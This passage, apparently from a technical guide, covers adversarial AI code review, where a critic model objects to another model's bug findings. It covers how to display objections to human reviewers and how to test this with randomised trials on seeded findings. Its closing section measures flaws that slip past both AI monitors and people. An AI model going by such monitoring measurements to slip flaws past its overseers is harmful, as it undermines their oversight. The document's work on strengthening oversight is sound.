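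Qiu and Gill (2026) tested a stricter rule in *Adversarial Review*. In their protocol, one model reviews a code change and a critic checks the review. They ran it on 100 real pull requests (proposed code changes), and another model compared the comments with those of the human reviewers. The first version had an F1 score of 0.457, worse than the 0.495 of a single model working alone.

Two transcripts suggested why. In one, the reviewing model listed a real bug and several vague worries, and the critic endorsed them all and added another speculative bug. In the other, the critic pointed out a real bug but gave in when the reviewing model replied confidently without citing any code.

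Qiu and Gill then limited the critic to three verdicts:

- It agrees with the review.
- It disagrees and cites code that contradicts a claim.
- It has a concern but can't cite any such code.

When the critic raised a concern, the reviewing model had to cite code that confirmed or refuted its claim, and drop the claim if the code refuted it. The critic was not allowed to use a concern to dismiss a claim. With these rules, the F1 score rose to 0.533, the highest of the five arrangements tested. Two independent models without a critic came next, at 0.503.

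The result is promising but not strong. The researchers wrote the rules after studying failures on the same benchmark, and they tested no human readers. A valid comment also counts as an error if the human reviewer didn't make it. They report good results on writing and repairing code too. With review, the system solved 75.2% of 500 repair tasks, compared with 71.6% without it, and used about 4.5 times as many tokens. But those experiments used the old version, so they don't show that the evidence rules help.

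The third verdict is still worth copying, because some good objections can't be supported by citing the code. For example, the live refund system might handle only one request at a time. The third verdict keeps this objection and marks it as unproven, whereas a rule against uncited objections would remove it.

An objection can satisfy the evidence rules and still be irrelevant. In one of the repair tasks, the reviewing model raised the question of what would happen if a user called a certain function separately, and the critic didn't flag this as outside the task. The coding model changed its patch to handle this case, and the patch failed the tests. A simpler patch written without review passed. A critic should therefore also have to state which part of the finding its evidence would disprove.

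### Making wrong dismissals expensive

A team can tell the critic that attacking a true finding is worse than letting a false one through. Suppose the first error costs $w$ and the second costs $m$, and the critic thinks the finding is false with probability $q$. It should object only if

$$q\,m > (1-q)\,w, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{w}{w+m}.$$

With equal penalties the threshold is 50%, and if the penalty for a wrong attack is three times as large, it is 75%. In the earlier example, 60 of the 100 reported findings were false, so $q$ is 60% for a critic with no information about a particular finding. That critic would object to the finding under equal penalties but not under the higher penalty.

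This reduces the number of bad objections and the number of true findings wrongly dropped, but more false findings then reach the reviewer. A penalty stated in a prompt also works only if the model's estimate of $q$ is reasonably accurate. It is more reliable to apply the penalty when choosing among several drafts. McAleese and colleagues generated 28 critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

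$$\text{quality score} + \lambda \times \text{number of passages criticised}.$$

Raising $\lambda$ produced critiques that caught more bugs but also contained more spurious claims. The researchers didn't know which setting would help human raters most. A reviewer of surviving findings probably needs a low $\lambda$, since most of those findings are true.

### Checking objections before display

Ordinary code can check an objection's citations just as it checks a finding's. The system can also test any prediction in an objection. Jin and Chen propose doing this with a filter that runs both the original program and the model's "corrected" version against a set of tests. If the original already passes, the objection has little support. For the refund function, the system could send two simultaneous requests and count the payments. As before, the test would prove nothing if it never got the timing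 right.

Another model can check relevance, which ordinary code can't, but it may make the same mistakes as the critic. The critic in the first version of Adversarial Review was itself a checker, and it approved speculative claims. A person could also remove bad objections, as the contractors did with CriticGPT's, but that uses the expert time the filter was meant to save. Any check will sometimes remove a good objection, so the team should keep the removed ones and examine a sample.

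### Showing the critic's record

Some bad objections will reach the reviewer, and a record of the critic's past performance helps the reviewer decide how much weight to give each objection. The record should give the share of true findings and the share of false findings that the critic objected to, since a single accuracy figure is of little use. The ratio of these two shares is an objection's likelihood ratio. The record should also separate invented facts from irrelevant points, because reviewers need to check for them in different ways.

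Such a record takes time to build, because someone has to establish which findings were true. If 10 of the critic's first 20 objections were sound, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%. The critic may also judge some kinds of bug better than others, so the overall figure could mislead someone reviewing the double refund. When the team changes the model or its instructions, the old record no longer describes the current critic.

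## Choosing what to show, in what order and to whom

A team with a working critic still has to design the screen reviewers use. The right design depends on how many of the findings that survive the critic are true, which kind of error does more harm, and how well the reviewers know the material.

### Every finding, unresolved objections only, or on request

Attaching a counterargument to every surviving finding is the simplest rule, but it takes the most reviewer time. If each counterargument takes two minutes to read and check, 40 findings take 80 minutes, and reviewers spend much of that time on objections that a test has already refuted. Always showing an objection also encourages false balance and habituation.

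If only ten of the forty objections are still open, attaching just those takes 20 minutes. But reviewers may put too much trust in a finding shown without an objection, as people did with news stories that carried no warning. Every finding therefore needs at least a short label, such as "objection refuted by a test" or "critic did not run".

The third option is to let reviewers ask for the counterargument. Koon (2025) argues in *A Beautiful Mind* that people should decide when and where an AI contributes to their reasoning. But the reviewers who need the counterargument may not ask for it, because someone who believes a finding too readily has little reason to look for an objection. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence trusted the AI less. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what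 it claimed".

A reasonable compromise is to put objections that a test has refuted behind a link and show the others by default.

### The full argument or the evidence it cites

In the Google DeepMind study, evidence without the AI's verdict was the only display that reliably improved accuracy. A more recent study, *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), suggests that an explanation can also help if it points to specific evidence. It observed 23 experienced trivia players who competed in teams. On some questions, a team agreed on an answer, saw answers, confidence scores and explanations from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question.

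The AIs wrote their own explanations, which were not randomly assigned, so the ones that cited clues may have been better in other ways too. Gor and colleagues also looked at which features of an explanation predicted that the AI was right and which predicted that people would choose its answer. Grounding in evidence was the only feature near the top of both lists. People also favoured explanations that contained quotations or repeated words from the question, but these features were much weaker predictors of a correct answer. A critic could therefore gain undeserved trust just by quoting code, so each quotation should link to the line in its context.

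Full explanations sometimes help. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave people logic questions from the US law school entrance test, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, and those who also saw its explanation were right 72.5%. The explanation group accepted more of the AI's correct answers (89% against 63%) and corrected more of its wrong ones (48% against 28%), so they were better at telling the two apart. Each group had only 20 people, but the difference was large.

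The same researchers found no reliable benefit from explanations for visual puzzles. This may be because a law school question contains everything a reader needs to check the reasoning, while a written explanation of a visual pattern is harder to check. The argument about the row lock is like a law school question in this respect only if the relevant lines of code are next to it.

A team could also turn the objection into a question, such as "Does the function release the lock before it sends the money?" *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a similar approach. On 122 questions where a model was unsure, seeing its two best answers helped people when the model was right but not when it was wrong. People who instead worked through smaller questions, without the model's answers, stayed close to their unaided accuracy in both cases, so the smaller questions avoided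 over-reliance but didn't help much.

### Before or after the reviewer's own judgement

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known test of making people think before they see advice. It asked 199 people to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates in a meal and replace it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

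| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Own choice first, click or wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | | 64% | 48% |

The three ways of slowing people down did not differ reliably. Together they reduced over-reliance, but overall accuracy barely changed, so they must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% on those meals. With a gain of 19 points when the AI is wrong and a loss of 5 when it is right, slowing people down breaks even when roughly 80% of the AI's suggestions are right, if both kinds of error are equally bad.

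People who liked the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a team that chooses a display by asking reviewers which one they prefer may choose badly. Other obstacles can make people warier without making them more discerning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a 400-person trial of a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. All three reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't help people rely on the AI more appropriately.

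In adversarial review, a reviewer can't easily form a judgement before seeing any advice, because the finding is itself advice. Reading the whole refund function without knowing what to look for would take a long time and might reveal nothing. It is more practical to show the reviewer the finding and the code, ask how likely the finding is to be true, and only then show the objection. This keeps the critic from influencing the reviewer's first judgement, though the finding can still influence it.

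Revealing the material in stages also shows what each part adds. Cohen and colleagues had 27 people solve visual puzzles alone, then with the AI's answer, then with an explanation as well.

| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The answer improved people's accuracy, but the explanation only made them more confident. Because a counterargument argues against the AI's claim, it might instead make reviewers less confident, also without changing their accuracy.

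Recording a first judgement gives reviewers only limited protection against being swayed by the AI. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* made their own estimates first but still shifted them towards the AI's, whether or not this made them more accurate. People can also hold on too firmly to their first answer. In the staged experiment, each additional point of confidence went with 42% lower odds of adopting a conflicting answer from the AI. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no may make a first judgement easier to revise, because moving from 40% to 70% doesn't feel like admitting a mistake.

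### With or without the reply

The trivia tournament shows why a reviewer who has already formed a view should see the reply. Teams rarely failed to adopt a correct answer from an AI. But when a team's first answer was wrong and one of its two AIs agreed with it, the team failed to adopt the other AI's correct answer 64.5% of the time. A maintainer who already thinks the lock makes the refund function safe is in the same position when they read an objection that agrees with them.

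The reply also has drawbacks. It adds text, it gives the finding's side the last word, and a model can write a fluent reply defending a false finding. A short reply that cites one checkable fact reduces all three. For the double refund, the reply only needs to cite the line that releases the lock and note that nobody has run a test. If the first model has no answer to the objection, the screen should show "unanswered" so that reviewers don't assume a reply exists elsewhere.

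### The critic's verdict and confidence

A critic model can report whether it still rates a finding as false and its confidence in that rating. Showing the rating and confidence to experienced reviewers is risky, because a similar display made practised raters less accurate in the study by Jain and colleagues.

Confidence scores from different models are also hard to compare. When trivia teams chose an answer because of the AIs' confidence scores, they were right only 52% of the time. Showing the first model's 90% confidence beside the critic's 70% could lead reviewers to make the same kind of comparison.

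People can still do worse with a model's help when its confidence is hidden. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues showed people up to three possible answers from a model in random order, each with a short rationale but no confidence score. On questions the model got wrong, majority decisions by three people were right 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% of the time without it. On questions the model got right, accuracy was 7.3 percentage points higher with the help. The comparison wasn't designed to establish cause, but the rationales may have been persuasive enough to mislead people even without a score.

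It is better to replace the critic's confidence with a measured frequency, such as "45 of the last 50 findings with this label were true". Reviewers can then use the number without knowing how the critic arrives at its confidence.

### One reviewer or several

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether an AI that objects can help groups make decisions. In 120 small groups, 350 people predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group saw a prediction from an AI that was right about 56% of the time on these cases. In most groups, GPT-3.5 acted as a devil's advocate, arguing against either the AI's prediction or the group's majority. It either made three short objections at the start or took part in the discussion.

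Of the four versions of the devil's advocate tested, only the one that argued against the AI and responded to people during the discussion made groups more accurate than those without a devil's advocate. The effect was small, and with four versions tested, it could easily be chance. People in these more accurate groups also felt least successful. No version reliably changed how often groups followed the AI when it was wrong.

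An attached counterargument is most like the three fixed objections to the AI's prediction. Groups given these objections followed correct predictions slightly more often, though this too may have been chance. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect that a fixed objection will improve a group's decisions. It gives somewhat more reason to let reviewers question the critic, provided the critic doesn't repeat itself. Some participants began to ignore the devil's advocate when it kept making the same point.

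The effect was much larger in a newer experiment, *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), in which 138 groups of three tried to choose the best of three job candidates. Each person knew some facts that the others didn't. In some groups, an AI summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and argued for another candidate when the group agreed too quickly. With the AI, 57% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 33% without it. It made no difference whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. Because the AI did all three things, the results don't show how much arguing for another candidate contributed.

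Three reviewers who read the same screen don't have separate facts to share, so they may gain much less from a discussion than reviewers who know different things. A team would do better to choose, for example, one person who knows the database and another who knows the payment provider. Each should record a probability before they talk, because their estimates lose the value of being independent once they have influenced one another.

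The critic may also help a junior reviewer disagree with a senior one. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior participant said of an AI devil's advocate, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." But another thought it wasn't worth the mental effort if the decision would be the same anyway.

### Training reviewers

People can learn to correct for a model that is always too confident or too cautious. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge whether an AI was right about which colour was more common in a cloud of moving dots. The colours were equally common, so the AI's stated confidence was the only useful clue. Participants were given the correct answer after each of 50 trials.

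| The AI's confidence | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

Of the people given the reversed scale, 44% had still not learned to use it well by the end. Reviewers could probably get used to a critic that always exaggerates, but if its most forceful objections tend to accompany true findings, the team should fix the critic rather than rely on training.

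Reviewers will learn more slowly from a real critic than people did in this experiment, where the confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. Feedback in real review also arrives late or never. A team can provide faster feedback by training reviewers on old findings with known outcomes and telling them the answer after each one.

Reviewers also need to judge their own certainty, which is a different skill. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated how likely it was that white blood cells in images were cancerous. They first practised with an AI that was right 94% of the time. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model. Another saw corrected probabilities, which were often close to 0% or 100%, and a third saw only the AI's verdicts. All three groups were then tested without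 the AI.

Only the group that saw the cautious probabilities became better calibrated, with its calibration error falling from 0.063 to 0.041. It didn't improve more than the others at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. The novices had started out too certain, so imitating a cautious AI helped them. Reviewers who are already too hesitant might become less well calibrated.

The paper cites earlier research in which feedback on outcomes did not improve people's calibration. That doesn't contradict Li and Steyvers, whose participants were learning to interpret an AI's confidence, not how much to trust themselves. Training on old findings can teach reviewers how much to trust the critic. To improve their own calibration, they may also need to see examples of suitably cautious probabilities.

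### The double refund as a review card

A review card, the screen for a single finding, combines these choices. There is little evidence for the individual fields on the card. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-written code, lists validation logs, records of reasoning and AI-to-AI review among the kinds of evidence that researchers still need to test.

Suppose the double-refund finding goes to maintainers who know the payment code well. In this queue, 90% of surviving findings are true, and a needless patch does half as much harm as a missed bug.

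The card should state how sure reviewers need to be to accept a finding. The calculation is the same as for the critic's threshold for objecting. If accepting a false finding is $k$ times as bad as rejecting a true one, a reviewer should accept any finding whose probability of being true is above $k/(1+k)$. Here $k$ is 0.5, so the threshold is 33%.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | The function can refund an order twice if two requests arrive together |
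| Code | Line 212 locks the row, 214 checks the status, 215 releases the lock, 219 sends the money, 224 writes "refunded" |
| Objection | The row lock makes the second request wait |
| Reply | Line 215 releases the lock before line 219 sends the money |
| Status of the objection | Answered by argument, not tested |
| Not checked | Whether the payment provider rejects duplicate refunds |
| Severity | Disputed, because a daily refund limit may keep the loss small |
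| Record | 90 of the last 100 surviving findings in this queue were true |
| Threshold | Accept if at least 33% sure |
| Decision | Accept, reject or request a test, and enter a probability |
| Behind a link | The full exchange and a list of what the critic could see |

The objection takes up one line because it will rarely change the decision. At 90% precision, the odds are 9 to 1 that the finding is true, and the threshold for rejecting it is 1 to 2. An objection this strong would justify rejection only if it appeared at least 18 times as often beside false findings as beside true ones. It mainly helps by directing the maintainer to the lock, which also helps in writing the patch. The card doesn't ask the maintainer for a first judgement, because 90% is well above the precision at which that step is no longer worth the effort.

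### The same finding in a low-precision queue

Now suppose the finding comes from a scan of old software that the team has just taken over. The reviewers don't know the payment code, and only 40% of surviving findings are true. An AI agent also rewrites the function whenever a reviewer accepts a finding. Accepting a false finding therefore does three times as much harm as rejecting a true one, which raises the threshold for acceptance to 75%.

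| Field | Change from the first card | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | The reviewer sees only the finding and the code, and enters a probability before the rest appears | Precision and cost: resisting false findings matters more here |
| Code | A short explanation accompanies each line | Skill: the reviewers don't know how the function works |
| Objection and reply | Both appear in full, with every step linked to a line | Skill: the reviewers need the reasoning to understand the dispute |
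| Severity | Hidden until someone accepts the finding | Precision: most findings are false, so most disputes about severity don't matter |
| Record | 20 of the last 50 surviving findings were true | Precision |
| Threshold | Accept only if at least 75% sure | Cost |
| Test | Two simultaneous requests on a copy of the system, required before acceptance | Precision and cost: an argument alone is not enough |
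| Second reviewer | Someone who knows payments judges the finding separately before acceptance | Skill and cost |

The test is necessary because the finding starts at a probability of 40% and must reach 75%. With the rates assumed earlier for replies and tests, a convincing reply would raise the probability to only 47%, while a passed test would raise it to 84%. If the test doesn't produce a double payment, the finding should go to the payments specialist, because the timing may have been wrong.

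The longer explanations should be temporary. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (Suh, Alperin and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an AI devil's advocate should adjust the depth of its explanations to the user's expertise, but does not test this. As reviewers learn the payment code, the team can move the full exchange behind a link and keep the one-line objection and reply visible. The test and the 75% threshold should stay until precision improves or a mistaken acceptance does less harm.

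## Testing whether counterarguments help in a given review process

Nearly all the evidence behind the two review cards comes from other tasks, such as fact-checking and trivia. A team can find out how its own reviewers react by running a randomised trial on findings already known to be true or false.

### Four versions of each finding

Each finding in the trial exists in four versions, and chance decides which one a reviewer sees. For the double refund, the versions are:

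| Condition | What the reviewer sees besides the finding and the code |
|---|---|
| Finding alone | Nothing |
| Counterargument | The critic's argument that the row lock makes the second request wait |
| Cited evidence only | The line that takes the lock, highlighted, with no argument |
| Irrelevant objection | A paragraph of the same length, arguing that only logged-in customers can request refunds |

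If the team plans to show the first model's reply in live review, the second version should include the reply and the third should highlight the lines it cites.

The evidence-only version tests whether the critic's prose adds anything to the code. The irrelevant objection shows how much reviewers react to an objection regardless of its content. Researchers who study AI explanations use a similar control, the placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but gives no information. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested this control on a program that recommends food. The study had only 30 people in three groups, but it found that people may trust a system about as much with empty explanations as with real ones.

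*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reports a larger effect on accuracy, from a reanalysis of an experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that influenced the AI raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlighting random words raised it by 7. Without the random-highlighting condition, the whole 10-point gain would have looked like a benefit of the explanation.

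Asking reviewers which version they prefer won't show whether counterarguments help. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) found in an experiment that people were about as satisfied with placebic explanations as with useful ones, but scored higher on a puzzle when given the useful ones.

A weak objection can raise confidence in a finding, so an irrelevant objection isn't perfectly neutral. The team should compare the real counterargument with both the irrelevant objection and the finding shown alone. Someone who knows the code should check that each irrelevant objection is true and has no bearing on the finding.

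### Findings with known answers

*Known Good, Known Bad* (Lavinda, 2026) proposes testing an AI's scientific judgement with matched cases, one verified and the other identical except for a single changed fact. The refund function can provide such a pair. The finding is true of the original code but false of a copy that holds the lock until the function has written "refunded". Reviewers who give the same answer for both have missed the difference in locking.

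Lavinda's pilot consisted of six conversations with ChatGPT about a student chemistry experiment. ChatGPT at first missed two of five planted errors. It caught both after the user said that a teaching assistant thought something was wrong, but the same remark made it raise speculative doubts about the verified results. A trial of counterarguments in a review process likewise needs to include true findings, to show whether the counterarguments make reviewers doubt them.

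The seeded findings must also pass the team's real critic, as live findings do. If the critic removes 80% of false findings, the team needs about 100 false ones to end up with 20. The team then saves the critic's counterarguments to the remaining findings and shows those exact texts throughout the trial. If the critic wrote a new objection each time, two reviewers in the same condition would read different things. The team should also save the critic's model version and instructions.

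Wrong labels can distort a trial's results. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) had 12 AI models judge pairs of correct and faulty hardware designs. An audit of 120 pairs found six in which the "faulty" design worked properly and had failed its test only because of quirks in the simulator. Those six pairs accounted for half of all the bugs the models had seemed to miss. The team should therefore confirm each label with a test and have a second person check it.

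### What each reviewer does

*Towards a New Paradigm of Scientific Discovery with Socialized Artificial Intelligence* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that a team could adapt. The researchers plan to have 50 students review manuscripts but had not started recruiting when they published the design. Each student locks an initial review before learning whether they will receive AI feedback. The researchers generate all the feedback beforehand, and students who don't receive it spend the same amount of time on an unaided second look.

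In a trial of counterarguments, the steps would be:

1. The reviewer reads the finding and the code and enters a probability that the finding is true.
2. The system locks that answer and reveals the extra material, if any.
3. The reviewer takes a second look, with the same time limit in every condition.
4. The reviewer enters a new probability, accepts or rejects the finding, and names the line of code that decided it.

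Reviewers who see only the finding should also get a second look at it. People sometimes change their minds just because they have thought for longer, and those changes shouldn't count as an effect of the counterargument.

Recording both a probability and a decision is worthwhile because it may not be possible to infer one from the other. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) discusses an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, in which no single rule linked people's probabilities to their yes-or-no answers. In the same experiment, accuracy did not clearly differ between people who made their own prediction first and people who saw the AI's straight away. Asking for a first probability may therefore not distort the results much, but if live review won't include that step, some reviewers in the trial should skip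 it.

The line of code shows whether a reviewer was right for the right reason. A team can partly automate scoring these answers. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), three models from different companies voted on whether a review had identified each planted error, and one model rechecked unclear cases with the full paper. All three agreed 93.5% of the time, although about a third of the cases still needed the recheck.

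The screen should also log which files reviewers open, because they may read the critic's paragraph instead of the code. In the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues, 83% of people who saw no written explanation opened all the evidence, compared with 55% of people who saw one kind of explanation and 57% of people who saw the other.

### How many findings the trial needs

Suppose the team wants to detect an improvement as large as the one Si and colleagues measured, where correct judgements of false claims rose from 35% to 56%. The number of judgements of false findings needed in each condition is

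$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.474}{0.0441} \approx 84.$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of seeing an effect that isn't there, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

That formula holds only if all judgements are independent, but one reviewer's judgements tend to be similar. If each reviewer judges five false findings and those judgements have a correlation of 0.1, the number of false findings needed per condition grows by a factor of $1 + (5-1) \times 0.1 = 1.4$, to about 118. If a quarter of the findings are false, each condition needs about 470 findings in total.

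If 24 reviewers per condition judged 20 findings each, each condition would produce 480 judgements, 120 of them on false findings. All four conditions would take 96 reviewers and 1,920 judgements, or 320 hours at ten minutes per judgement. Several reviewers can judge the same finding, so the team could use as few as 80 findings, with each going to 24 reviewers, six in each condition. But the results would then depend on only 20 false findings, so a larger pool is better.

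Smaller improvements need much larger trials:

| Correct judgements of false findings | False findings judged per condition | All findings judged per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 35% to 56% | 118 | 470 |
| 35% to 50% | 233 | 930 |
| 35% to 45% | 521 | 2,090 |

The trial also has to be large enough to detect harm to true findings. The same experiment found a fall from 87% to 73%. Detecting a fall of that size takes about 300 judgements of true findings per condition when each reviewer makes 15, and this trial has 360.

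A change in discrimination ($d'$) is harder to detect. Even if all the judgements were independent, $d'$ would have to change by about 0.55 for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. The two displays that Si and colleagues compared differed by 0.02. The trial can therefore show that counterarguments make reviewers stricter, but it will miss a modest improvement in telling true findings from false ones. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many judgements.

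Few teams have 96 reviewers, but a smaller team can have each reviewer work in all four conditions, on different findings, so that differences between reviewers largely cancel out. The number of false findings needed then falls to about $84 \times (1 - 0.1) = 76$ per condition, and the total to about 1,200 judgements, or 100 each for 12 reviewers. However, a reviewer who has just read ten objections may see a finding without one as safer. Presenting each condition in its own block, in a different order for each reviewer, reduces this problem but does not remove it.

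Four conditions allow six pairwise comparisons, one of which could look significant by chance, so the team should choose its main comparison before the trial starts.

### What the patterns mean

The table compares each result with the finding alone unless it names another condition.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Reviewers accept fewer false findings and as many true ones, and $d'$ rises | The counterargument helps them tell true from false |
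| They accept fewer of both, $d'$ stays the same and the threshold $c$ rises | They have only become warier |
| The irrelevant objection has the same effect | They are reacting to the presence of an objection |
| The cited evidence works as well as the counterargument | The team can show the code and leave out the prose |
| The Brier score improves but decisions don't change | The counterargument helps only if the team uses the probabilities, for example to decide what to test |
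| Reviewers agree more but are no more accurate | They may share an anchor |
| Only the time per finding rises | The counterargument costs time and adds nothing |

The first probability shows whether a counterargument corrected some reviewers and misled others, which an average would hide. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts cases by whether the person's first answer was right, whether the AI was right and whether the person switched. In their planned trial, Yao and colleagues will count a change as harmful whenever a student withdraws or weakens a correct criticism without good reason. The equivalent here is a reviewer who first believes a true finding and then rejects it after reading the counterargument.

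Yao and colleagues will also decide in advance how large an increase in harmful changes is cause for caution. They won't treat a statistically insignificant increase as proof of safety, since 50 people are too few to rule out harm. A small team should follow both rules.

### Comparing reviewers with accepting everything

The test also has to compare every condition with simply accepting all surviving findings, which needs no reviewers. The framework by Guo, Wu and colleagues makes this comparison in terms of cost and separates two reasons why reviewers might fall short of the best possible result: accepting too many or too few findings, and accepting the wrong ones.

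Multiplying the earlier example of 48 survivors by ten gives the 480 judgements in one condition. Of these findings, 72 of the 360 true ones and 60 of the 120 false ones have a strong counterargument. Suppose the penalty is 2 for accepting a false finding and 1 for rejecting a true one, and that reviewers accept 290 findings, of which 235 are true.

| Who decides | True findings rejected | False findings accepted | Cost |
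|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody: accept everything | 0 | 120 | 240 |
| The reviewers | 125 | 55 | 235 |
| An ideal reader who must also accept 290 | 120 | 50 | 220 |
| An ideal reader with a free choice | 72 | 60 | 192 |

When free to choose, the ideal reader accepts the 348 findings with weak counterarguments and saves 48 compared with accepting everything. The reviewers save only 5. Of the 43 they miss, 28 come from accepting too few findings ($220 - 192$) and 15 from choosing the wrong ones ($235 - 220$). Guo, Wu and colleagues call the first reliance loss and the second discrimination loss, and divide each by the possible saving of 48, which gives 58% and 31% here.

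These reviewers would gain most from seeing the acceptance threshold on the card. If the discrimination loss were larger, they would need better evidence or a test. Accuracy alone would have been misleading. The reviewers are right 62.5% of the time, while accepting every finding is right 75% of the time, yet the reviewers do slightly less damage.

In the original framework, a person chooses between the AI's answer and their own first answer, while a reviewer chooses between accepting and rejecting a finding. The ideal reader's performance is also harder to calculate from real data. If a team treats every counterargument as unique, calculating from the trial's own results will make the ideal reader look perfect. Guo, Wu and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases and checking the result on data they held back. A team could group findings by each objection's label and rated strength.

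The method has already changed how researchers interpret one experiment. In a study with law school entrance questions, explanations failed to improve results, and the original researchers blamed over-reliance on the AI. The reanalysis found that following the AI too often accounted for very little of the loss, and that most of it came from following the AI on the wrong questions. In the hotel review experiment, the AI was so much better than people that even an ideal combination of the two barely beat the AI alone. No display can help much when the possible gain is that small, and a small pilot can reveal this before a team pays for a full trial.

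### Whether seeded findings are too easy

The main objection to seeding is that artificial mistakes are easier to spot than real ones, and Mahmud's benchmark supports this. On the same 42 hardware designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real bugs but 9 of 504 bugs made by changing a single operation. They wrongly rejected the correct designs about equally often in both comparisons. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) reports a far larger gap for AI code reviewers, which scored 0.847 out of 1 on synthetic bugs and 0.066 on real ones.

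People show a similar gap. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) studied 917 programming students whose AI assistant sometimes gave them code with a planted bug. When the first answer contained a planted bug, the students' next step succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% for a natural bug. The researchers warn against attributing this gap to difficulty alone, because they planted bugs only in code that already worked, while natural bugs often came from a badly worded request.

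Planted errors that are too easy to catch distort a comparison between conditions less than an estimate of reviewers' skill, because every condition uses the same errors. They become a serious problem when reviewers already catch nearly all of them, because the counterargument has nothing to improve. The first errors planted for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) were so basic that models caught them at once. The researchers made subtler errors by deleting text, such as a sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. A pilot in which reviewers see only the AI finding should show whether the planted errors leave room for improvement.

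Reviewers may also recognise seeds. Airport X-ray machines insert images of weapons into scans of real baggage to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of these images, and 34% appeared to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic situation, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners can learn to look for such flaws instead of the weapons.

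Careful construction can make seeds hard to recognise. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) creates realistic bugs by learning from real fixes and reversing them. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026), programmers with over five years of Python experience couldn't reliably tell bugs planted by a model from natural ones. A team can test its own seeds the same way, by mixing them with real findings and asking colleagues to guess which are which. *WitnessGym* (2026) describes a version that uses AI judges and adds some deliberately clumsy fakes to check that the judges can recognise a fake at all. But a seed that looks natural can still be easier to judge than a real finding, so passing this test answers only half of the objection.

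The best seeds are real findings from the team's own past that have since been confirmed or refuted. They have the right style and difficulty, but they are biased towards findings that could be settled, and long-serving reviewers may remember them. Using both old findings and constructed matched pairs is a reasonable compromise if the team reports the results for each separately. If counterarguments help with the matched pairs but not with the old findings, the result for the old findings deserves more weight.

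### Monitoring after launch

A trial measures particular reviewers, models and findings, all of which change. Continued seeding can detect some of those changes, and reviewers' own impressions are a poor substitute for it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent and were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure.

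*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes measuring the share of seeded flaws that neither AI monitors nor people catch. To measure this for adversarial review, the team has to insert some seeds before the critic runs. If the critic lets through 20% of false findings and reviewers accept 46% of those, about 9% of all false findings get past both. If the critic removes 10% of true findings and reviewers reject 35% of the rest, the process loses about 41% of the true ones. Seeds inserted after the critic would measure only the reviewers' part of that loss.

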